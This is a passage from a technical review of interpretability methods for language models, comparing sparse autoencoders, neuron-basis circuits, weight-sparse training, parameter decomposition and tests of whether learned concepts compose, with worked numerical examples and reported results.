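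A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts causing its decisions. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* gives examples of interventions that removed an unwanted concept. These show that those concepts have some effect, but not that their labels describe everything they do. Guide Labs also says, in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, that the model learned thousands of concepts it was not trained to learn, including British spelling and a single concept for "you" across six languages. This answers the worry that a fixed list prevents discovery, but it also means that the original list was incomplete.

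### Disagreements on the same model

The criteria can rank dictionaries for the same model in opposite orders. Makelov and colleagues tested SAEs on GPT-2 Small by removing one latent and adding another, then checking whether the model gave the answer it would have given to the edited sentence. Ordinary ReLU SAEs trained on the task reconstructed the model's activations well but were much worse at these edits than a supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionary.

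Makelov and colleagues consider an imaginary SAE with a latent for every combination of the three attributes, or about 100,000 latents. It would reconstruct every sentence almost perfectly with one active latent, so it would be ideal by error and sparsity. Its descriptions of sentences would also be short. If each role has about 220 possible names, Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula gives 24 bits for the single compound latent and 47 bits for three separate ones. The compound dictionary is some 220 times as large, but including the bits needed to describe it would reverse the comparison only for small data sets. However, changing one name would mean replacing the entire code. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes, and the compound dictionary fails by that standard.

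The conflict also occurs with SAEs used in practice. SAEBench found that Matryoshka SAEs were much better than other designs at separating features, although their reconstructions were slightly worse. Better separation is a good reason to accept the extra error if the goal is to change one property of a model and leave the others alone, but it may not be if the goal is to replace the model's activations with reconstructions and keep its behaviour intact.

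## Whether one basis can serve a whole network

Comparing dictionaries for a layer assumes that one dictionary can describe everything the network does with that layer. But many later parts of the network read the same activation, and they may not all need the same units. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq has described a hypothetical network in which no single dictionary fits all of those parts.

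### Animals and attributes

Researchers who use SAEs usually assume three things about features:

- Each feature $i$ has a single number $c_i$ as its value.
- The network can read this value by projecting the activation $x$ onto the feature's direction, so $c_i \approx d_i\cdot x$.
- The activation is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its value, so $x=\sum_i c_i d_i$.

Bushnaq thinks many people take the third assumption to follow from the other two. His example keeps the first two and breaks the third.

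Suppose a language model has directions for 1,000 animals, only a few of which are active at once. Within the activation space, all 1,000 lie in a 50-dimensional subspace whose axes are attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, so each animal's direction is a particular mixture of attributes. Some of the model's circuits, which are groups of connected parts that do one job, use the animal directions to look up facts about elephants or parrots. Other circuits use the attributes. One might connect a furry animal in the room with allergies, and another might use the size direction for houses or economies as well as animals.

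The animals alone account for the whole activation, and so do the attributes. Writing $c'_j$ and $d'_j$ for the attributes' values and directions:

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i d_i=\sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j d'_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i d_i+\sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j d'_j=2x$$

If a dictionary gave each of the 1,050 directions the value that circuits read, it would therefore produce an activation twice as large as the real one. For example, with just two attributes, let size be (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and bear (0.8, 0.6), and take a text about a bear.

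| Dictionary | Code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | bear 1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Attributes | size 0.8, furriness 0.6 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Both, at full strength | bear 1, size 0.8, furriness 0.6 | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Both, at half strength | bear 0.5, size 0.4, furriness 0.3 | (0.8, 0.6) |

The half-strength code reconstructs the activation, but none of its values matches what a circuit reads. Halving the lengths of the directions instead would keep the values correct, but a circuit that reads the bear direction would still get half its input from the bear latent and the other half from size and furriness (0.32 and 0.18).

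The choice of dictionary determines which circuits look simple in a diagram. With the animal dictionary, a circuit that looks up facts about elephants has one connection, to the elephant latent, but the allergy circuit has a small connection to each of the 1,000 animals. With the attribute dictionary, the allergy circuit has one connection and the elephant circuit has 50. A dictionary that combines the animal and attribute latents, each at half strength, makes every circuit look complicated.

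Bushnaq suspects that such cases are common, because a network contains many circuits and he sees little reason for them to share a basis. His example shows only that such cases are possible.

### Whether "elephant" is more than its attributes

Some readers objected that the attributes are the real units in this example. If an elephant is just a sum of attributes, the model has no separate direction for "elephant". It would represent a tiny, furry, pink elephant with no trunk the same way as a rabbit with those attributes. Learning "elephant" would then be the same mistake for an SAE as learning "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle".

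Bushnaq replies that the model can still vary an elephant's attributes to some extent. If the elephant direction has length one and spreads over 50 attributes, its coefficient on each is typically about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14. If its coefficient on "tiny" is negative, adding "tiny" at full strength would lower the elephant reading from 1 to about 0.86, and a circuit could still recognise the elephant. The model could not change all 50 attributes at will, but it could not do so with random directions in 50 dimensions either, because those overlap by about the same amount.

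Bushnaq accepts that one can call the attributes the base units. But every direction is also a combination of neurons, which does not make neurons the easiest units for understanding a network. He thinks the elephant direction matters because circuits read it. He therefore defines a primitive by how the network uses it, while his critics define it by what it is made of.

One reader tested the idea by imagining further training that taught the model how many points each animal's name scores in Scrabble. New circuits might then read an elephant direction that included the score, while old circuits kept reading the original mixture. Labeling both directions "elephant" would be misleading. Bushnaq agrees, but points out that an ordinary feature direction could also shift during training while older circuits kept reading the previous one.

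He also thinks the problem would remain if each animal's direction included a part of its own, separate from the animal's attributes. He seems right if circuits read the whole elephant direction, including the attributes. But if they read only the separate part, one dictionary of animal labels and attributes would work for every circuit. The activations could be the same in both cases, so we have to look at the circuits to tell which is true.

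### Features of the activations and of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq make this point more generally in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025). They distinguish features of the activations, which help describe the statistics of one layer, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. They worry that SAEs and similar methods find the first kind when researchers want the second.

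Suppose a model receives pairs of numbers that always fall on a complicated curve, but processes the two numbers independently. An SAE could learn latents for segments of the curve, even though the model doesn't use the curve in its computation.

A network's own calculations can also leave structure that it never uses. Suppose ten neurons each apply ReLU to a scaled and shifted copy of a number $t$, and the next matrix takes a weighted sum of their outputs to approximate $t^2$. Only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, given by the sum's weights, affects the result. An SAE trained on the ten outputs has no information about those weights and would probably miss that direction. The direction is easy to find here from the next matrix, but it would be much harder to find in a layer where 40,000 neurons computed 80,000 such functions at once, each spread over ten neurons. The SAE's latents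 might still have sensible labels, because each would respond to inputs connected with some function.

Sparsity is not a reliable guide to which units the model uses. Suppose there are two groups of nine features, with three active in each group. Giving each feature its own latent takes 18 latents, six of them active. Giving a latent to each pair, with one feature from each group, takes 81 latents, nine of them active. A well-tuned SAE would learn the separate features here. If only one feature were active in each group, it would learn the pairs, because one latent would be active instead of two. In both cases, the model's later layers might use either the separate features or the pairs.

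Several readers answered that interventions can solve the problem, since removing a latent shows whether the model uses it. Chughtai and Bushnaq grant that this gives some evidence, but removing a direction that is only close to the right one would also have an effect. Another reader argued that latents for "red square" and "blue square" are useful to people even if the model treats colour and shape separately. The reply was that neurons also contain all the right information in the wrong form. This is a fair objection if the goal is reverse engineering, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether an activation contains information about squares.

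The post acknowledges that its examples are not a knockdown argument, hence the "may" in its title. It recommends using information about how later layers process the activations, or decomposing the weights directly. A critic of the second option noted that someone who knew every weight of a classifier still couldn't tell whether it was safe without knowing what its two classes stood for. Even with a perfect decomposition of the weights, one would need example inputs to interpret its parts.

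### Axes that the architecture singles out

Before training a new set of units, one can check how well the network's own neurons work as a basis. Researchers call the neuron axes of an MLP a privileged basis because its nonlinear function treats them differently from other directions. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the point by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, so rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

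Like word embeddings, the residual stream has no such axes, because one could transform all its coordinates and undo the change wherever the network reads them. If the model also rescales activations to a standard size, the transformation has to be a rotation.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons did not test neurons fairly, because they used the MLP's outputs, which a matrix has already converted into the residual stream's coordinates. Arora and colleagues instead used the values before that matrix. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on matching verbs to subjects, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is".

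They gave each neuron a score for its estimated effect on the choice between the two verbs, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and fixed the rest at their average values. If $m$ is the model's average preference for the correct verb, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1, and the model without that circuit should score 0.

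Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs. They were still slightly larger than circuits of SAE latents until the researchers switched to a scoring method called RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation when calculating a unit's effect. With RelP, about 200 of Llama's more than 450,000 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect scores, and neurons did as well as SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because they are the model's own units.

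The researchers then asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 high-scoring neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including ones for Dallas, Texas and "say a capital". The groups matched those Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude using learned features. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Adjusting one "say a capital" neuron could change the answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

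These results show that a small circuit doesn't always need a learned dictionary, but they don't show that neurons are primitive concepts. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The model seems to get "Austin" from a combination of neurons that each mean something else. A circuit made of individual connections needed at least tens of thousands of them to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness. Arora and colleagues admit that reasonably complete circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

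### Training with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers tried to make the circuits themselves simpler by training transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as many units as they could by fixing them at their average values. The remaining circuits often contained neurons and residual-stream coordinates that matched natural concepts, with a few understandable connections between them.

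Requiring a network's weights to be sparse gives even its residual stream preferred axes. A component that reads only the first of two coordinates has weights (1, 0), but after a 45-degree rotation of the stream it would have weights (0.71, 0.71). Because the rotation makes the zero weight nonzero, the sparsity constraint favors aligning the network's variables with its coordinates.

Sparser weights made the models less capable, though increasing the model's size improved the trade-off. In the post announcing the work, the researchers doubt that the method will ever be practical for training the most advanced models. They aim instead for a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps comparable to GPT-3. They also have preliminary results on using sparse models to explain an existing dense one. Without such a link, we learn from a weight-sparse model's units only how a network built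 to be readable divides a task, and an ordinary network may divide it differently.

### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition takes an ordinary trained network and divides its weights into parts, leaving the activations whole. In current versions, each part of a weight matrix $W$ has a direction $v_c$ that it reads and a direction $u_c$ to which it writes:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{T},\qquad Wx\approx\sum_c u_c\,(v_c\cdot x)$$

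This avoids the double counting in Bushnaq's example because the parts have to add up to the weights, not the activation. Suppose one part of a matrix reads the bear direction, (0.8, 0.6), and another reads the furriness direction, (0, 1). For a text about a bear, they read 1 and 0.6, which are the values their circuits need.

However, the weights alone do not determine this division. The same matrix is the sum of a part that reads size and writes $0.8u_1$ and a part that reads furriness and writes $0.6u_1+u_2$. As with activations, choosing between exact decompositions requires a further principle. Parameter decomposition looks for parts that the network needs on as few inputs as possible.

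*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method in this line, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. It splits a network's weights into parts that must add up to the original weights, with a penalty that keeps each part simple. For each input, it estimates which parts matter most, runs the network with only the top $k$, and trains them to reproduce the original output. The method needs a great deal of memory because each part takes up about as much as the whole network.

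*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these large parts with the smaller ones described above, called subcomponents. It also trained a second network to predict which subcomponents each input needs. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then extended the approach to transformers.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to decompose the weight matrices of a whole language model, apart from those that convert tokens to and from vectors. In their method, VPD, each subcomponent receives an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each token. The researchers then run the network with altered weights

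$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{T},\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1$$

and penalise any change in its output. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Some of these strengths are random, and an adversarial search picks others to do as much damage as possible. Further penalties keep the importances low, discourage subcomponents that many inputs need, and keep the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

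Testing many combinations is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. If one subcomponent adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does. VPD therefore has to treat both as important. The test also rules out a decomposition that gives every input its own subcomponent, because some combinations would include subcomponents meant for other inputs, which would change the output.

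### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different sets of subcomponents. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model needed to predict text equally well.

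| Weights | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The "unimportant" subcomponents evidently still contribute something, since removing them all does more harm than setting them to random strengths. The adversarial search reveals a larger weakness. The KL divergence between the original output and the new one, which is zero when predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. The researchers hope to improve this, but they do not think complete robustness is desirable, because the search can exploit random noise in circuits that hardly matter.

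VPD showed little feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. Single-layer and cross-layer transcoders used nearly all the extra latents they were given. This is good evidence that the size of the VPD decomposition depends more on the network than on the number of subcomponents available. But researchers still choose the penalties, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is. VPD also needed fewer active units than transcoders for the same accuracy, though this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objectives.

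The subcomponents did not follow the model's own divisions. An attention layer consists of several heads, which researchers often study separately. In one layer, a pair of subcomponents directed attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing their interaction destroyed that attention in every head where it had been strong or moderate.

The sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows that a small circuit can be misleading. After "lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six subcomponents, the probability rises to 0.895. Four of them carry information about "princess", including that the word is feminine, and the other two respond to the verb. But when the adversarial search varied the remaining subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the small circuit leaves out the parts that suppress competing predictions. A circuit of 150 subcomponents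 kept the probability at 0.443. One of the six also responds to scientific texts, so even these subcomponents may not be atomic.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a subcomponent that responds to the start of an emoticon, such as a colon, so that it output the direction for "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This edit directly tests what the subcomponent does, though the researchers chose an unusually easy case. A conventional fine-tuning method with 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

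Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use parameter decomposition on a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B. Their method learns activation features and weight components together, and ties each component to the features it reads or writes. They report recovering the mechanisms the model uses to complete sentences about Mary and John. Tying the components to activation features reduces the number of possible decompositions and makes training easier at this scale. It also makes the result depend on those features, so a poorly chosen activation dictionary could lead to poor weight components.

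## Whether codes combine when concepts combine

If a dictionary is a compositional basis, we should be able to predict the code for a phrase from the codes for its words. Researchers first tested this kind of prediction on word vectors, using analogies. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman", and took the word with the nearest vector, "queen", as the answer.

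However, the usual scoring excluded the three words in the question as answers. The linguist Tal Linzen pointed out in 2016 that the nearest word is often one of those three. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "man", (1, 0.2) for "woman", (3, 1) for "king" and (3, 1.6) for "queen". The calculation gives (3, 1.2), which is closer to "king" than to "queen". With "king" excluded, the answer is "queen", although the step from "man" to "woman" is only a third as long as the step from "king" to "queen". A correct answer may therefore show only that related words have similar vectors.

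### Adding an adjective

Bolik and colleagues ran a similar test on SAE codes. They call their prediction about phrases like "yellow shovel" the union-of-properties hypothesis:

$$S(\text{yellow shovel})\approx S(\text{yellow})\cup S(\text{shovel})$$

Here $S$ is the set of active latents, regardless of their values.

They first checked that an SAE can meet this condition when activations are sums of features. They generated activations in 50 dimensions from 10, 50 or 100 nearly orthogonal directions, each present with probability 0.2, and trained ReLU SAEs on them. For each pair of features, they compared the latents active for the pair with the union of those active for each feature alone. The overlap (the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either) was typically between 0.8 and 1. In 1,000 dimensions, the overlap was low for narrow SAEs but rose sharply once an SAE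 had about as many latents as there were features.

With 5,000 features, some SAEs passed even though they had fewer latents than features. These SAEs probably did not recover the features individually, because the average training activation contained about 1,000 features, as many as the space has dimensions. Bolik and colleagues warn that very narrow SAEs may pass only because many inputs share the same latents.

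For real models, they wrote 200 chains of phrases, each starting with a noun and adding up to five adjectives. They put every phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded the latents active on the noun, which comes after the adjectives and can therefore receive information about them through attention. If $t_0$ is the noun alone and $t_k$ is the noun with $k$ adjectives, the lost-latent rate is

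$$R_k=\frac{|S(t_0)\setminus S(t_k)|}{|S(t_0)|}$$

If 50 latents are active on "shovel" and 15 of them are no longer active on the same word in "yellow shovel", the rate is 0.3. Under the hypothesis, it should be close to zero.

The rate was typically between 20 and 60 per cent. The models included Gemma 3 from 270M to 27B parameters, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. With one adjective, the rate tended to rise with depth and levelled off at about 50 per cent in the later layers. Further adjectives raised it by roughly 20 percentage points, but the first usually raised it most.

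TopK SAEs cannot pass this test because they activate a fixed number of latents for each token. If $k$ is 64 and the adjective activates 16 new latents on the noun, 16 old ones have to turn off, a loss of 25 per cent. This may explain some of the losses in GPT-2, whose SAEs use TopK. It does not explain the losses in Gemma and Mistral, whose SAEs can activate a different number of latents for each token.

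Some of the losses may be correct. A latent for nouns that come straight after "a" should turn off in "a yellow shovel", which would fit the finding that the first adjective matters most. Replacing the adjective with a nonsense word would show how much of the loss is unrelated to the adjective's meaning. The rate also counts a latent that drops just below its threshold the same as a strongly active one that turns off.

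### What happens to the lost latents

Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier layers to look for the lost latents. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active earlier in the same phrase, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower in Gemma's early and late layers, stayed at about 40 per cent in Llama, and reached about 80 per cent in Mistral. An SAE can be inaccurate on activations from a layer it was not trained on, but these results suggest that the information often reaches the noun and later fades or changes form.

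The encoder computes a value for each latent before applying its nonlinearity. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80 per cent of the lost latents that had been active earlier had values near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative values. The activation no longer pointed along those latents' encoder directions, but it did not point the opposite way. In Mistral, nearly all the values were negative.

Interference could turn latents off by accident. Suppose a latent has an encoder value of 0.1, and the adjective adds a direction that lowers it by 0.15. ReLU then sets the resulting −0.05 to zero, although the noun's own contribution hasn't changed. To test this, the researchers added mixtures of up to 2,000 random decoder directions to the noun's activation. They scaled each mixture to the activation's length, so the change was large.

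In some layers of the Gemma models, mixtures with positive weights caused about as many losses as real adjectives, but the losses from mixtures did not grow with depth in the same way. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, mixtures with positive, negative or mixed weights all caused high losses, yet real adjectives caused about as many losses in these models as in Gemma. Interference may contribute to the losses, but it does not explain the overall pattern.

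Absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one, is another possible cause. If it were the main cause, Matryoshka SAEs should lose fewer latents, because their training discourages absorption. But they lost latents in much the same pattern as other SAEs did. This is only weak evidence against absorption, because all the Matryoshka SAEs were trained on Gemma 3 and the others on different models.

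The experiment does not show whether the network or the SAE is responsible. The toy model shows that SAEs can produce unions when activations are sums of independent features, so real activations must differ from the toy ones in some way that affects the codes. The network may represent a shovel differently once it is yellow. Or the network may simply add "yellow", and the SAE may describe the result with other latents. Comparing activations directly would help to distinguish these possibilities. If "yellow" changed the activations for "shovel" and "bucket" in the same way, the network would be adding and the SAE would be responsible.

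### Categories and typical members

Sets of active latents carry some meaning. When Bolik and colleagues grouped 30,000 text snippets by the latents they shared, one group consisted mainly of passages about political conferences. The researchers then tested whether these sets match human concepts better than the original activations do, using 1970s psychology studies in which people rated how typical things were of their categories. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

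They put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and measured the similarity between words, using cosine similarity for activations and the share of active latents that two words had in common for SAEs. A clustering algorithm then sorted the words into as many groups as there were human categories. The table shows how well the groups matched the categories at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

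| Model | Activations | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The last column gives the best of six SAE results for each Gemma model, which favours the SAEs. Even so, they have no clear advantage over the activations.

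The results for typicality were even weaker. For each category, the researchers ranked the members by their similarity to the category's name and compared this ranking with the human one. For most categories, the correlation was close to zero with both SAE latents and activations, so the SAEs did not cause the failure. The models may still have information about typicality, because a network could represent it without placing "robin" closer to "bird" than "penguin" is.

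### Combinations missing from the training data

Combining familiar parts in new ways is a stricter test than describing familiar phrases. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that researchers often confuse the claim that a network stores concepts by adding their directions in its activations with the claim that a linear probe can read them back. The first doesn't imply the second. In their example of a million concepts with 100 present at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the concepts and a linear one needs about 20,000, ignoring constant factors. Many language models have a few thousand dimensions.

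The problem already appears with three concepts in two dimensions. Take the three directions at 120 degrees again, but double the length of the first:

$$A_1=(2,\,0),\qquad A_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad A_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Each concept has a strength $z_i$ between 0 and 1, and at most two are present at once. The training data contain concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. The task is to detect whether $z_1$ is above ½.

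A linear probe can do this perfectly on the training data with a boundary through (1, 0) parallel to $A_2$. Concept 2 then moves activations along the boundary and never across it. But concept 3 moves them in a different direction. For the new pair, the probe reports that $z_1$ is above ½ only when

$$z_1>\tfrac12+\tfrac12 z_3$$

If both strengths are 0.8, the probe gives the wrong answer. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its accuracy on the new pair is 75 per cent.

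The encoder of an SAE can fail in the same way. In this example, the encoder row (0.5, 0.29) gives the correct value for concept 1 in both training pairs, and the row (−1, −0.58) does the same for concept 3. When concepts 1 and 3 are both present at 0.8, the activation is (1.2, −0.69). The two rows then give 0.4 and −0.8, and ReLU changes the second value to zero, so the code halves the strength of concept 1 and misses concept 3. No row could give the correct value for concept 1 in every pair, because it would have to be at right angles to both $A_2$ and $A_3$.

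Per-sample inference avoids this by solving for each code separately. Given the three directions, it searches for non-negative strengths, at most two of them above zero, that reproduce (1.2, −0.69). The only solution is 0.8 for each of concepts 1 and 3, and the method can find it even though this pair is new. On larger problems, Barin-Pacela and colleagues use an algorithm called FISTA, which starts with a code of all zeros and repeatedly adjusts the values to reduce the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, typically in 100 steps or more. An SAE encoder is much faster because it computes the code in a single step, but it must use the same weights for every activation.

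### Whether the encoder or the dictionary fails

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran larger synthetic tests with between 50 and 10,000 concepts, 10 of them present at a time. The training data never combined concept 1 with concepts from the second half of the list, and the test data always did. When FISTA was given the true directions, a simple classifier trained on its codes detected whether $z_1$ was above ½ with about 97 per cent accuracy. When the method also had to learn the directions, the classifier's accuracy was 92 per cent with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe. Classifiers trained on SAE codes did not consistently outperform those trained on the original activations.

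To test whether the problem was the SAE's encoder or its dictionary, the researchers kept the learned dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA. For most SAEs, the average correlation between the codes and the true strengths remained between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with about 0.75 to 0.95 for a dictionary learned using FISTA. This is their main evidence that the dictionary is the problem.

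TopK SAEs were an exception when there were only 100 concepts, because their encoders were weaker than their directions. The directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and per-sample inference using them reached a correlation of about 0.87, but only about half of the latents that the encoders activated were correct. In the example with three concepts, a larger encoder made the SAE's codes nearly perfect on familiar pairs, but it still treated activations from the new pair as if they came from the old ones.

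With 5,000 concepts or more, dictionaries learned with FISTA also had the wrong directions, and at 10,000 concepts the correlation fell to about 0.3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore see dictionary learning at large scale as the key open problem. However, these runs used only 5,000 training activations, so with 10,000 concepts each one appeared about five times on average, too few for any method to learn much. The tests with 100 concepts are better evidence against SAEs. In those tests, FISTA learned an almost perfect dictionary from 1,000 activations, while SAEs improved little or got worse as the number of activations rose to 100,000.

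Failures in these tests cannot come from the network, because the synthetic activations are exact sums of directions. No benchmark for real language models withholds known combinations of concepts, so the researchers could only compare the methods on ordinary text classification. Across eight data sets for Gemma-2-2B, the average accuracy was 95.8 per cent with FISTA, 94.6 per cent with a TopK SAE and 95.6 per cent with the original activations. The results show that per-sample inference is practical with 16,384 latents, but not that it handles new combinations better in real models.

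### Adding interactions to the decoder

In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024), Adam Stein and colleagues reported that existing unsupervised methods found concepts that did not combine into a good description of the whole example. They attributed this to the methods, not the networks. In the activations they studied, directions for different attributes, such as colour and shape, were roughly at right angles, while directions for rival values of one attribute were not. Their method searched for concepts with this structure, and they reported that these concepts combined better than those from earlier methods on image and text data.

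PolySAE, by Koromilas and colleagues, changes the combining rule itself by adding products of latent values, such as "star" times "coffee", to the decoder. With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own direction. PolySAE therefore compresses the code $z$ into a shorter list $u=U^{T}z$ and uses the squares and cubes of some of its entries:

$$\hat x=b+C_1u+\lambda_2C_2u^2+\lambda_3C_3u^3$$

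The squares and cubes apply to each entry separately and typically cover only the first 64 entries. The matrices $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ convert the results into directions, and $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are learned weights. Squaring a sum multiplies its terms together, so if one entry of $u$ is $z_{\text{star}}+z_{\text{coffee}}$, its square contains the term $2z_{\text{star}}z_{\text{coffee}}$. On GPT-2 Small, the change adds about 3 per cent more parameters.

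The researchers tested PolySAE with three kinds of SAE on each of four models. They measured how well a single latent could identify a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment. The table shows F1 scores as percentages, averaged across the three kinds of SAE.

| Model | Ordinary SAEs | PolySAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 |
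| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 |

PolySAE's average gain over the ordinary SAE is about 8 points when the classifier can use one latent, though the gain is much smaller for Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. The average gain falls to about 5.5 points when the classifier can use five latents, and for TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B the ordinary SAE is ahead by 7 points. PolySAE may concentrate information about each property in fewer latents, which is useful, but these tests do not measure whether latents combine correctly.

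Koromilas and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the product terms represent composition. In GPT-2, the strength of the interaction between two latents had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often they were active together, so the interactions reflect more than co-occurrence. GPT-4o-mini also rated 70,000 pairs with noticeable interactions on how well the interaction matched the combination of the two concepts, and 12 per cent scored above 0.9. This result is hard to judge without ratings for random pairs.

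In a steering test, the researchers added the directions for two latents to GPT-2's activations and checked whether a target word became more likely. PolySAE's directions worked better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of 27 combined concepts. With PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil", the model completed a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL". With the ordinary SAE's directions, it wrote "Trans Mountain pipeline", which also carries Canadian oil. The test left out PolySAE's product terms, so it suggests that training with interactions improves the individual directions, but it doesn't test whether the interactions themselves steer the model.

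The case for PolySAE assumes that the network combines concepts in ways that a sum cannot capture. If the network's activations contained many such interactions, a decoder with product terms should reconstruct those activations better. PolySAE's reconstruction error was lower than the ordinary SAE's in three of the 12 comparisons, equal in two and higher in seven. Its better classification scores therefore give little evidence that the network itself combines concepts by multiplication.

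### Reading concepts in sequence

Matching pursuit leaves the decoder additive and changes the encoder. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Costa, Fel and colleagues build an SAE around this older algorithm, which finds the active latents one at a time. It chooses the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this on what remains.

The matching pursuit encoder is designed for hierarchies in which concepts at different levels have directions at right angles, while concepts at the same level may overlap. Let "bird" be (1, 0, 0), "robin" (0, 1, 0) and "penguin" (0, 0.6, 0.8). A text about a robin might have the activation (2, 1, 0). Projecting this onto all three directions at once gives 2 for "bird", 1 for "robin" and 0.6 for "penguin", so the encoder needs some way to suppress "penguin". Matching pursuit first selects "bird" and subtracts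 it, leaving (0, 1, 0). It then selects "robin" and subtracts that, which leaves nothing to activate "penguin".

The number of steps can also vary without retraining, so a longer phrase can use more latents, whereas a TopK SAE uses a fixed number. Each additional step reduces the error or leaves it the same. Costa and colleagues report that on synthetic hierarchies, only their SAE preserved the relations both within and between levels. SAEs trained specifically for hierarchies, such as Matryoshka SAEs, did not preserve both. Their SAE also found concepts shared between images and text in models that process both. They attribute the failures of ordinary SAEs to the assumption that every useful feature can be read independently in a single linear step.

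Barin-Pacela and colleagues object that matching pursuit never revises its earlier choices. Suppose a text mentions a robin and a penguin, with true strengths of 1 and 0.8. The algorithm first selects "robin" and gives it 1.48, because the two directions overlap. It then gives "penguin" only 0.51. FISTA adjusts both values together and would recover the correct strengths, apart from a small reduction caused by its penalty. Matching pursuit is therefore better suited to combining "bird" with a species than to combining two species in the same sentence.

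## Whether the effects of latents add up

An SAE's decoder adds the directions of its latents, but the model's later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum. So even if the SAE assigns "robin" and "penguin" the right strengths, those strengths don't determine the two latents' combined effect on the model's output. The effects of latents are guaranteed to add only if everything between the activation and the measured output is linear, apart from a constant.

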